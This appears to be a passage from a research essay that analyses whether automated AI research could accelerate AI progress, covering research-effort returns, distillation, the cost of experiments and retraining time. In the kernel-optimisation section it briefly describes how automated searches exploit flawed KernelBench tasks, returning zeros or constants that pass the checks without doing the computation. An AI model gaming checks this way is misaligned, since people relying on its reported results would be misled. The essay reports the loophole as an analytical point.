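There is a good case for giving that estimate less weight, because it removes everything the transformer contributed, including the gains already available at small scale. Forethought's calculation with training compute held at 10^18 operations keeps those gains and gives a doubling time of about 13 months, which corresponds to an r of 0.74 instead of 0.10.

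Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02 a year, also understates how much the sources disagree. He averages the uncertainty within each source but does not add the differences between them, so one of his four inputs, 0.09, is far below the range.

### Why these ratios do not rank the kinds

All four ratios have the same denominator, so inference gets a higher r than pretraining only because its measured efficiency rose faster. Dividing by that denominator adds no information about how much work went into either.

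Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 work on inference and 750 on pretraining. A year later it has 2,400, with 1,000 on inference and 1,400 on pretraining. Total staff has grown 2.4-fold, close to the rate Tadepalli uses, but the inference team has grown fourfold and the pretraining team less than twofold. With the efficiency gains from the table, the returns are:

inference: 1.17 / ln(4) ≈ 0.84

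pretraining: 0.99 / ln(1.87) ≈ 1.6

With these invented staff numbers, pretraining has nearly twice the returns of inference, and inference's returns fall below the threshold of 1. Nothing published rules the numbers out.

A further problem is that the pretraining estimate ends in 2023 and the staff figures begin in late 2022, so they overlap by only about a year. Whitfill and colleagues cite slower growth in OpenAI's staff, 1.6-fold a year. If research effort grew at that rate while developers made the pretraining gains, r for pretraining would be 2.1, well above the 1.36 for inference.

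Even with equal effort and matching periods, the difference in speed would be too small to establish which improved faster. If both rates have the log-normal uncertainty that Tadepalli assigns them, the chance that inference improved faster than pretraining is only about 62%. Choosing another training study reverses the order. The sixfold rate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an r of 2.1, and Scher's median of 16-fold gives 3.2.

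The measures also track different things. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) warns against directly comparing progress on a fixed image-recognition target with the cost of running an application. Many methods help with both training and inference, so the two rates partly reflect the same research.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill came closer to measuring effort separately in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Epoch AI published in November 2025. They counted research papers in each field and estimated an r of 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). These intervals overlap too, and paper counts are an imperfect measure of effort because research in one field can contribute to progress in another. Language models rely on residual connections, for example, which add a layer's input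 to its output, and much of the work behind them came from computer vision. Both estimates also concern training rather than inference.

Ho and Whitfill tried a different measure using OpenAI's staff and compute. Staff grew at 0.85 a year and research compute at 1.3, and they gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, its rough share of research spending. With software efficiency growing at 1.1 a year, r is:

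1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Under their simplest assumption about how labor and compute combine, holding compute fixed would cut the returns that matter for an explosion to about a third, which would put all of their estimates below 1. Switching from counting papers to counting company resources lowers r for language models from 1.89 to 0.96, a much bigger difference than the one between inference and pretraining in Tadepalli's sources.

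### What it would take to find out

A company could largely settle the question with its own records. For each kind of work, it would need the hours worked by its researchers and paid experts, the tokens used by automated researchers, and the compute used for experiments, all for the same months as the gains. It would also need to count earlier work, because r depends on cumulative effort. A new inference team can double its cumulative effort in months, while an old pretraining group may need years.

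The company would need to record gains just as carefully. For pretraining, it could track the compute needed to reach a fixed score with post-training held constant. For inference, it could track tokens per task and compute per token on the same chips. It would also need a consistent rule for dividing credit when research helps with both. Some companies may already have much of the staff data. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic's unpublished breakdown of its model research weights each category by staff time.

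Records alone would still leave cause and effect unclear, since a company tends to move people towards whatever is already working. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose an experiment that varies data and algorithms separately to measure how much progress comes from each, as Patel and Han later did at small scale. Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

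These experiments would mostly show how data and compute affect research. To compare returns across kinds of research, a company could randomly assign similar teams to inference or pretraining and vary team size. Automated researchers would make this easier, because copies of one model have the same ability and the company can repeat the trial many times. Inference would be easier to test than pretraining, since a team can measure a kernel's speed on existing chips. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing training methods at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which very few organizations can afford.

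## How far distillation can make frontier capability cheap to run

Cheaper inference speeds up AI research only if the cheaper model can still do the work. One way to get such a model is distillation, in which a student model, usually a smaller one, learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, the text gives one right answer for each prediction. After "The capital of Australia is", the next word is Canberra. In distillation, a teacher model gives a probability for every possible token, perhaps 90% for Canberra, 8% for Sydney and 2% for Melbourne, so the student can also learn that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

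Both models read the same passage and output their probabilities. The training process calculates the student's loss, which measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's, and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce it:

loss = −Σ p(teacher) × ln p(student)

The sum runs over all possible tokens. If the student assigns the three cities probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, its loss is 0.60. The loss is lowest, at 0.38, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Training repeats this process over billions of tokens.

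A company that wants to learn from a competitor's model usually sees only the text it produces. The company can still fine-tune the student on answers written by the teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls "distillation" an inaccurate term for this, but most people use it for both methods.

Distillation differs from other ways of making a model cheap to run. Pruning and quantization modify a finished model instead of training another one. In overtraining, the developer trains a small model without a teacher, on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. A company can combine these methods, for instance by quantizing a distilled student.

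An early success was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) report that it had 40% fewer parameters and ran 60% faster, while keeping 97% of BERT's language understanding. They trained it to predict text and to match BERT's output probabilities and internal representations.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did something similar with its reasoning model R1, using several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as students. R1 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion parameters for each token. The table gives Epoch AI's scores and roughly how many copies of each model could run on the compute that one copy of R1 needs.

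| Model | Parameters used per token | Copies for the compute of one R1 | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 1.2 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 2.6 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 5.3 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 25 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

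Distilling for a fivefold saving lowers the score by less than five percentage points on MATH but by 22 points on GPQA, where the smallest student does only slightly better than guessing among four options. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

Transferring the skill is cheap. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. For the 14-billion-parameter student, training on them takes:

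6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^20 operations

This is less than a ten-thousandth of the 4 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train R1, although it excludes the student's pretraining, which Alibaba had already done.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied distillation during pretraining. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured how well they predicted ordinary web text. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own prediction error. In simplified form, their law is:

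L(student) = L(teacher) + g × (a/N^p + b/D^q)^s

L is prediction error, N is the student's parameter count, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and a, b, p, q and s are fitted constants. The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it rises as the gap widens between the teacher and what the student could have learned by itself.

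Improving the teacher therefore lowers its own error but raises g, and these changes have opposite effects on the student. The student benefits up to a point, beyond which a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the gap depends on how well each model can learn, which is only partly determined by size. So a company with a new frontier model can't assume that the model is the best teacher for a very small student.

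The teacher also costs compute. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, and then uses it to train a student with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. By the usual approximations:

training the teacher: 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^11) = 1.2 × 10^22 operations

running the teacher to produce probabilities: 2 × 10^10 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^21

training the student: 6 × 10^9 × 10^11 = 6 × 10^20

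Training the student takes 4% of the total compute. Without a teacher, the same total could have trained the student on 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 100 billion. When Busbridge and colleagues counted all the compute for a teacher used for a single student, ordinary training always gave the better result.

Distillation can be better than ordinary training if the teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to a certain training budget, which is higher for larger students. With enough compute and data, ordinary training always performs as well.

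A frontier AI company easily meets the condition about the teacher because it trains a frontier model anyway, and it can run a good student in millions of copies. But the results also suggest that distillation mostly saves training compute and does not let a small model do better than it could with enough ordinary training. This may not carry over to reasoning, because the experiments tested only text prediction, and a teacher's worked solutions contain steps that web text often leaves out.

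### Paying for cheap inference with training compute

Overtraining is the natural benchmark for distillation, since both aim for a small model that performs like a larger one. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that cutting inference compute tenfold through overtraining takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute. As a rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* also cites, they expect each technique that trades training compute against inference compute to save about one order of magnitude of one in return for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other.

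Take the earlier model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data. It needs 1.2 × 10^24 operations to train and 2 × 10^11 to produce each token. An equally good model with 10 billion parameters would need only 2 × 10^10 per token, but between 1.2 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 to train. The number of tokens it has to produce before the extra training pays for itself is:

at 10 times the training compute: (1.08 × 10^25) / (1.8 × 10^11) = 6 × 10^13

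at 100 times: (1.19 × 10^26) / (1.8 × 10^11) ≈ 6.6 × 10^14

Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day, so a company with that capacity would recover the cost in 6 to 66 days.

The harder problem is finding enough text. Using that much training compute on a model with 10 billion parameters would require 200 trillion to 2,000 trillion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Halving the running cost is more realistic. By the same trade-off, it takes two to four times the training compute, or 8 to 16 trillion tokens for a model with 50 billion parameters. Distillation is attractive partly because a student model can learn more from each token.

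A company can also make the opposite trade by using a weaker model and having it generate more tokens. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, compared with about 111,000 for the more heavily trained models. That is 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude (MIRI writes 1.4), which fits the rule of thumb. The increase in inference compute may be smaller, since a smaller model uses less compute per token. MIRI adds that the trade has limits.

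### How far cheap models trail the frontier

OpenAI's "mini" models show what a leading developer can do by distilling its own larger models. Epoch AI thinks, based on their speed, that they could have several times fewer parameters than the originals. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall, probably because a smaller network has less room to store facts. This loss may be tolerable for an automated researcher that has a search tool and can identify what to look up.

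More recent evidence comes from open-weight models. They are a loose stand-in for cheap models, because some are very large and their developers use many methods besides distillation. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's new Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI had found a roughly constant lag up to April.

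The size of the gap depends on the test. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and ranks twelfth on the latest index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the previous version of the index. The new version has more private questions and more software engineering and scientific research, so the older one may have understated the gap.

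Amazon released Ergo on December 1 for coding and agent work. Amazon (2026) compares it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the previous-generation Opus 4.8.

| Test | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 74.2 | 71.3 | 60.1 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding tasks) | 65.4 | 85.3 | 40.8 |
| FrontierML (machine learning) | 24.5 | 57.5 | 16.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 61.2 | 9.0 |
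| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private long tasks) | 20.5 | 60.1 | 5.7 |

Ergo beats the older model on all five tests, and beats Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE. But it solves only about a third as many of the very long tasks as Opus 5.5, and scores less than half as high on machine learning. The long tasks and machine learning are closer to what an automated researcher would have to do.

Ergo completed the private coding tasks about 3.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5 at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Allowing for failures, the saving per solved task is:

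10 × 65.4/85.3 ≈ 7.7-fold

If the same tenfold difference in cost applied to the very long tasks, the saving would be only 3.4-fold. Both figures assume that the company can recognize a failed attempt for free, but in practice people or other models would have to check the work.

The saving can also be smaller on other work. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran Ergo and Opus 5.5 through the same podcast-editing job. Ergo was three to five times cheaper, but it used 23% more output tokens and found 20 verified links, compared with 32 for Opus 5.5.

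A tenth of the price also does not mean a tenth of the compute, since prices include profit margins and Amazon runs Ergo on its own chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) gives Ergo's size as 1.1 trillion parameters, so it is not a small model. Ergo shows how cheaply a company can offer nearly frontier-level coding using some combination of methods, but it is weak evidence about what distillation achieves by itself.

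### How much distillation explains China's catch-up

Chinese companies have stayed fairly close to the frontier with much less compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation explains how Chinese companies stayed this close, access to a strong teacher model can replace a great deal of training and research.

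Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In September 2026, OpenAI alleged wide-scale distillation by Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as it takes to distill R1.

Other researchers dispute the conclusion. When US officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, some pointed to a lack of evidence and others to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). 祁 also credits Chinese companies with better algorithms, model designs and efficiency. Americans borrow from Chinese labs too, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

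Epoch AI's estimate falls between these positions. Epoch guesses that distillation makes training several times as efficient across a broad range of abilities, which narrows a tenfold compute gap without closing it. Its evidence includes Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of the method behind Olmo 3, so it explains only part of that gain. The gain can be much larger on narrow tests. The models distilled from R1 needed several times less pretraining compute to reach their GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude less to reach their MATH scores.

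tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, and consider distillation's influence plausibly significant. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A competitor that depends on teachers would slow down with them, while one with strong research of its own would keep going.

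Restricting access to the best models might test how much Chinese companies rely on distillation, but other things are changing at the same time. 祁 argues that American companies pulled ahead again in the second half of 2026, and suspects that AI-assisted research is an important reason. Artificial Analysis changed its index during the same period, and Chinese companies also have less compute, so the wider gap doesn't measure how much they relied on distillation.

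### More copies of what already exists

For a company automating its own research, distillation mainly provides more researchers at or below the level of its best model. With R1 as the teacher, the 14-billion-parameter student would allow 2.6 times as many copies. If the student were as good as R1, Forethought's exponent of 0.3 implies that software progress would be about 1.3 times as fast (2.6^0.3). The student's GPQA score is 12 points lower, so the gain would be smaller and could be negative for the hardest work.

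Distillation also gives a company only a one-time gain. Suppose a distilled student always costs a fifth as much to run as its teacher. When the company first adopts the technique, it can run five times as many copies for the same money. The factor remains five for every later generation. Distillation then raises the level of inference efficiency but not its growth rate. To keep gaining, the company needs better teachers or better ways to distill them.

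Part of the fall in inference costs at a fixed score probably comes from stronger teachers, which let a student of a given size reach scores that used to require a larger model. If frontier models stopped improving, distillation from the existing teachers could reduce costs somewhat further, but these savings would eventually run out.

### Whether repeated distillation can raise the frontier

Before distilling a teacher model, a company can amplify it by giving it more time, tools, many tries or help from other copies of itself. The company can then train a student to produce the amplified system's answers directly, amplify that student, and repeat the process. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a version of this, called iterated distillation and amplification, as a way to train powerful AI safely.

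DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2017 with a similar loop. A search through possible continuations found better moves than the network chose by itself. Training the network to predict those moves then made the next search stronger.

A language model can do something comparable on problems with checkable answers. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves each of a million problems on 10% of its tries. It makes 20 tries at each, writing 10,000 tokens every time, and a perfect check keeps the correct solutions, on average two per problem. The compute is:

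generating the tries: 10^6 × 20 × 10^4 × (2 × 10^11) = 4 × 10^22 operations

training on the correct solutions: 10^6 × 2 × 10^4 × (6 × 10^11) = 1.2 × 10^22

Together this is about 4% of the 1.2 × 10^24 operations used to pretrain the model. If the model then solves half of the problems on its first try, the company has a better researcher at the same running cost. The better model can attempt harder problems in the next round.

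There is some evidence that students can surpass their teachers. In some of Busbridge and colleagues' runs, the student predicted text better than its teacher, although under their fitted law a student can only approach its teacher's performance. They describe this as weak-to-strong generalization, in which a capable student learns more than a weak teacher's answers contain. But the result comes from a single round of text prediction with fairly small models. A stronger student overtaking a weak teacher is also different from a frontier model repeatedly surpassing itself.

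The loop depends on how well the company can tell good answers from bad ones. With the mediocre check described earlier, half the training data would be wrong. Problems the model never solves contribute nothing. The training may also mostly make existing abilities more reliable. Cheng and colleagues usually found this with reinforcement learning, which works in much the same way.

Repeated amplification is a credible way to raise frontier capability in mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the work. It is less convincing for choosing research directions, because a company may learn whether a choice was good only after an expensive experiment. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that broad reasoning ability typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning. On this view, a company that copies a competitor's answers still has to do much of the reinforcement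 learning itself.

When choosing the student's size, a company also has to trade off raising the frontier against making it cheaper to run. A student as large as its teacher has the most room to improve, but each copy costs as much to run as before. Making the student much smaller lets the company run more copies but loses some of the ability that amplification added.

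## What experiments cost and how long they take for each kind of research

A company may have to test hundreds of ideas to find one that works. Testing a faster piece of inference code can take minutes on a single chip, while testing a new pretraining method at full size can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Automated researchers could produce ideas much faster than chips can run large tests, so research that needs only small, quick tests may speed up most.

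Companies publish little about what their experiments cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that the number of experiments per researcher, counting only researchers who run them, reached a record in August. It gives no cost per experiment, and OpenAI's compute supply also grew a lot over the period. Published research gives some idea of the range of costs.

The cheapest pretraining example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. According to METR (2026), the record in March 2026 was 1.43 minutes on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips:

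8 × 1.43/60 ≈ 0.19 chip-hours

In the Apple researchers' larger comparison of datasets, training a model took 6 × 10^22 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that is about 42,000 chip-hours, enough for roughly 220,000 speedrun attempts. Experiments on inference code cost far less. METR's KernelAgent, which uses language models to speed up kernels, cost about $20 a task, according to *AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding*.

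| Kind of research | Example | Cost | How researchers judge the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference code | KernelAgent working on one task | about $20 | Same output in less time |
| Scaffolding | One run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | about $19,000 | Score on a set of tasks |
| Reinforcement learning | Khatri and colleagues' longest run | 100,000 chip-hours | Score on problems, and where it levels off |
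| Pretraining, small | One speedrun attempt | 0.19 chip-hours | Error in predicting text |
| Pretraining, larger | One model in the Apple comparison | about 42,000 chip-hours | Benchmark scores, and whether the gain lasts at larger scale |

These are examples and not typical costs. A company can save money by trying a scaffolding change on a few cheap tasks or stopping a reinforcement learning run early, but a cheaper test can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose an agent solves about half of 100 tasks. The difference between two such runs typically varies by about 7 percentage points by chance, so a real gain of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,600 tasks the variation is under 2 points, but the test costs 16 times as much. Using the same tasks in both runs reduces the variation somewhat.

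Reinforcement learning also has a delay that more chips can't always remove, because the model has to finish its attempts before it can learn from them. If each attempt took an hour and each training step waited for all of its attempts to finish, 200 steps would take more than eight days with any number of chips. Developers can shorten the wait by starting new attempts while training continues, but the model then learns partly from attempts by older versions of itself.

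### Why inference code suits automation

To check a new kernel, engineers run the old and new versions on the same inputs, compare the outputs and time both. They allow small differences, because doing the same sums in another order changes the rounding. The check takes minutes and doesn't require training a model. An automated researcher can write a version, measure it and use the result to write a better one, hundreds of times a day.

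This works only for changes that preserve the output. Quantization and distillation change what a model writes, so the company has to test the model's abilities again. Those tests cost about as much as tests of scaffolding, and chance affects their results in the same way.

Even the simple check can fail. METR removed 45 poor tasks from KernelBench, a collection of kernel problems, before measuring KernelAgent. Some had the same answer for every input. For example, one type of calculation turned a list of numbers into probabilities and averaged them. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the average depends only on the length of the list, and a program can return it without doing the calculation. In others, all the correct outputs were between −0.01 and 0.01, so a program that always returned zero might pass. An automated search for the fastest program that passes will tend to find such loopholes.

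On the remaining tasks, KernelAgent made the code 1.81 times as fast on average. It used o3-mini and other models that are now old. But the speedup also depends on the starting code, because ordinary research code is easier to speed up than kernels that specialists have already tuned.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the time to train large language models by 1%. That can save a lot of money on a frontier training run, but it is little progress, since researchers gain 1% about every four days at the usual estimate of a 2.7-fold gain in pretraining efficiency per year.

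OpenAI's gains from kernels in 2026 were larger: the 20% cut in serving costs mentioned earlier lets the same chips run 1.25 times as many automated researchers. With Forethought's exponent of 0.3, that speeds up software progress by about 7%. It is hard to judge how much human work such results replace, as METR (2026) notes about AlphaEvolve and similar systems, adding that developers mostly report their successes.

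### A 25% success rate on serving code

OpenAI's November data suggest that inference work is not easy to automate. OpenAI estimates that between August 1 and October 18, its agents, working without human help, completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

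One likely reason is that serving a model involves much more than kernels. The code may have to divide a model among many chips, manage their memory and handle thousands of requests at once. A program can pass every test on one chip and still fail under real traffic. Researchers may also give agents harder problems in serving than in monitoring, and the two percentages don't adjust for that.

A low success rate also matters less when failures are easy to detect, because the company can repeat the task and keep what works. If each try has a 25% chance of success, ten independent tries have a 94% chance of at least one success.

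Ten tries at monitoring a training run don't help in the same way, because the company may not know which agent is right until the run fails, and a missed fault can waste weeks of compute. A person may therefore still have to watch the training run at 79%, even though 25% could be enough to automate much of the kernel work. For serving code that can only be tested on a live system, 25% is low.

On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, agents succeeded without help 35% of the time in October, up from 13% in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone. According to its September report, more than half of the successful tasks of this length over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

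### What the nanoGPT speedrun found

The speedrun is a good test of how much cheap pretraining research can achieve. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters until its error in predicting web text falls to a set level. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

METR classified the records by where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, and adaptations of existing work contributed another factor of 3.0. Ideas invented in the contest contributed a factor of 1.6, or about 14% of the total improvement measured in doublings. Most of the early progress came from methods that researchers had developed elsewhere, often with far more compute. Inventions became more common later and made up a third of the records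 after January 2025.

Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a new library or adjusting a setting, together made training about 21 times as fast. This suits automated researchers, which can try many small changes. METR counts four records that credit an AI agent alongside a person, and rates all four ideas as shallow to moderate. One agent, Station, found that a setting had no effect in the compiled code, an error people had missed for months. But METR doesn't consider the agents' ideas clearly shallower than recent human ones, and nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts or how much compute the agents' ideas took.

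The best evidence that some of the gains carry over to large models is Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. It appeared in the third record, and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. Their decision suggests that Muon is useful at that scale, but it doesn't show how much compute Muon saves there. Other tricks may work only because the model is tiny, or because the contest rewards reaching one particular level of error.

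The contest's pace is also a poor guide to progress in pretraining. A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but two analyses that go back to the original GPT-2 in 2019 found that the operations needed for the task fell only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. The contest measures time, so code that uses the chips better also improves the result. The fall in operations is slower than the 2.7-fold estimate for pretraining as a whole, as one would expect if many gains depend on scale.

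In a day, 8,000 chips could run about a million speedrun attempts, but fewer than five training runs the size of those in the bigger Apple comparison. A company with fixed hardware could still test a huge number of ideas if the small runs reliably showed which ones would work in large models. Otherwise, most of the automated researchers would be waiting for a few large runs.

### Two estimates from the same companies

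Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for limited compute by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labor and research compute. (Tadepalli's σ is between research tasks.) They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff, wages, training compute and the rental price of chips. If σ is above 1, enough labor can largely replace compute, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute eventually stops extra labor from helping.

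They assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and chips for their research. In that case:

ln(research compute per person) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The estimate of σ in this version is 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per person (2^2.58). If companies can replace people with chips this easily, they should also be able to use more people to make up for having fewer chips.

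The other version assumes that tests have to grow along with the company's largest models. Research then depends on the number of tests close to the frontier:

experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is how many times smaller than the largest run a test can be and still be informative enough. If a test needs a thousandth of the largest run's compute, x is 1,000. A company that uses a third as much compute for research as for training can then run 333 such tests. If it increases both tenfold, each test also needs ten times as much compute, so it can still run only 333. With this version, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

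Suppose that labor and experiments have equal weight and that automation multiplies labor by 100. Effective research effort then rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, and not at all if σ is 0. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a fixed human workforce could produce one.

The two estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies responded to cheaper compute by using many more chips per person, which makes chips and people look like substitutes. But the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each frontier experiment cost more. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if people couldn't replace experiments.

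A technical reason to prefer the lower estimate is that adding training compute to the calculation changes σ drastically, which shouldn't happen if the basic version were right. However, the data behind the lower estimate are worse. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and applied the same one-to-three ratio to every company and year. They therefore assume that the number of frontier experiments is constant, even though they are studying how companies adjust it. Their wage figures also come partly from job postings, and their staff counts include people who do no research.

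I would not put much weight on either number.

Whitfill has since become less definite. In a July 2026 note for METR, he and a colleague list experiments, data, training compute and inference compute among the possible bottlenecks. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Which research can stay small

Both estimates combine all kinds of AI research, but some kinds need ever-larger tests more than others. A kernel test runs a small part of a model on one or a few chips. The test gets somewhat bigger as models do, but it doesn't have to grow with training compute, so a shortage of experiment compute should slow kernel work least.

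Scaffolding research needs the current frontier model, because a setup that helps a weak model may not help a strong one. But it needs only inference, and each test costs less when the price of running the model falls. Reinforcement learning research is harder to classify, because researchers can compare recipes on small models, but testing a recipe for long research tasks may require a model that can sometimes complete them.

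Pretraining changes whose benefit depends on scale are the least likely to escape. A small run may show no gain from a method that would greatly help a large model, or it may show a gain that disappears at larger scale. Automated researchers might find better ways to predict the results of large runs from small ones, which would raise x. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant, but if it kept rising, the number of useful experiments could grow on fixed hardware.

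An episode at OpenAI suggests that researchers usually have other experiments worth running. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. However, the replacement experiments may have been less valuable.

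### The time it takes to retrain

A successful pretraining experiment doesn't improve the automated researchers until the company trains a new model, which takes about three months at the frontier. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration but not prevent it, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, the company can train an equally good one in half the time.

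Suppose that without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because the company uses one doubling to halve the training time, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a more extreme case, where one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the company needs two, so the delay matters most in the fastest scenarios.

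This calculation assumes that training runs have already become shorter as progress sped up. Davidson also simulated a sudden start, in which software is already improving about ten times as fast as today but the first training run still takes 100 days. In one case, where three doublings of software double the pace, the simulated explosion takes 16 months instead of 5. With a first run of 30 days, the explosion takes 10 months. The delay would be longer if the company couldn't spread training over enough chips to finish it faster.

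Including retraining in Forethought's fuller model hardly changes the chance of compressing three years of progress into one. The chance of compressing ten years into one is 19% with retraining and 17% without it. The effect is small partly because the median acceleration is gradual. With r at 1.2, software has to double about 20 times before the pace doubles, and retraining raises that to 21. Forethought also counts training time in its estimate of the initial speedup, so the comparison measures only how retraining affects later changes in pace.

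Faster kernels, better scaffolding and further reinforcement learning don't require a new pretraining run. Davidson's simulations exclude these improvements, but he thinks that if the gains are large enough, progress could accelerate very quickly without retraining from scratch.

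## What cheaper inference buys when compute is fixed

A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among final training runs, experiments, automated researchers and customers. More efficient inference directly reduces the number of chips needed to run the researchers and serve the customers. The company can then keep the same number of automated researchers and give the freed chips to the large experiments those researchers would otherwise wait for.

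### How companies divide their compute

Final training runs take a small part of spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put their share at 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai (Zhipu AI) and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models that the companies never released and other research. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

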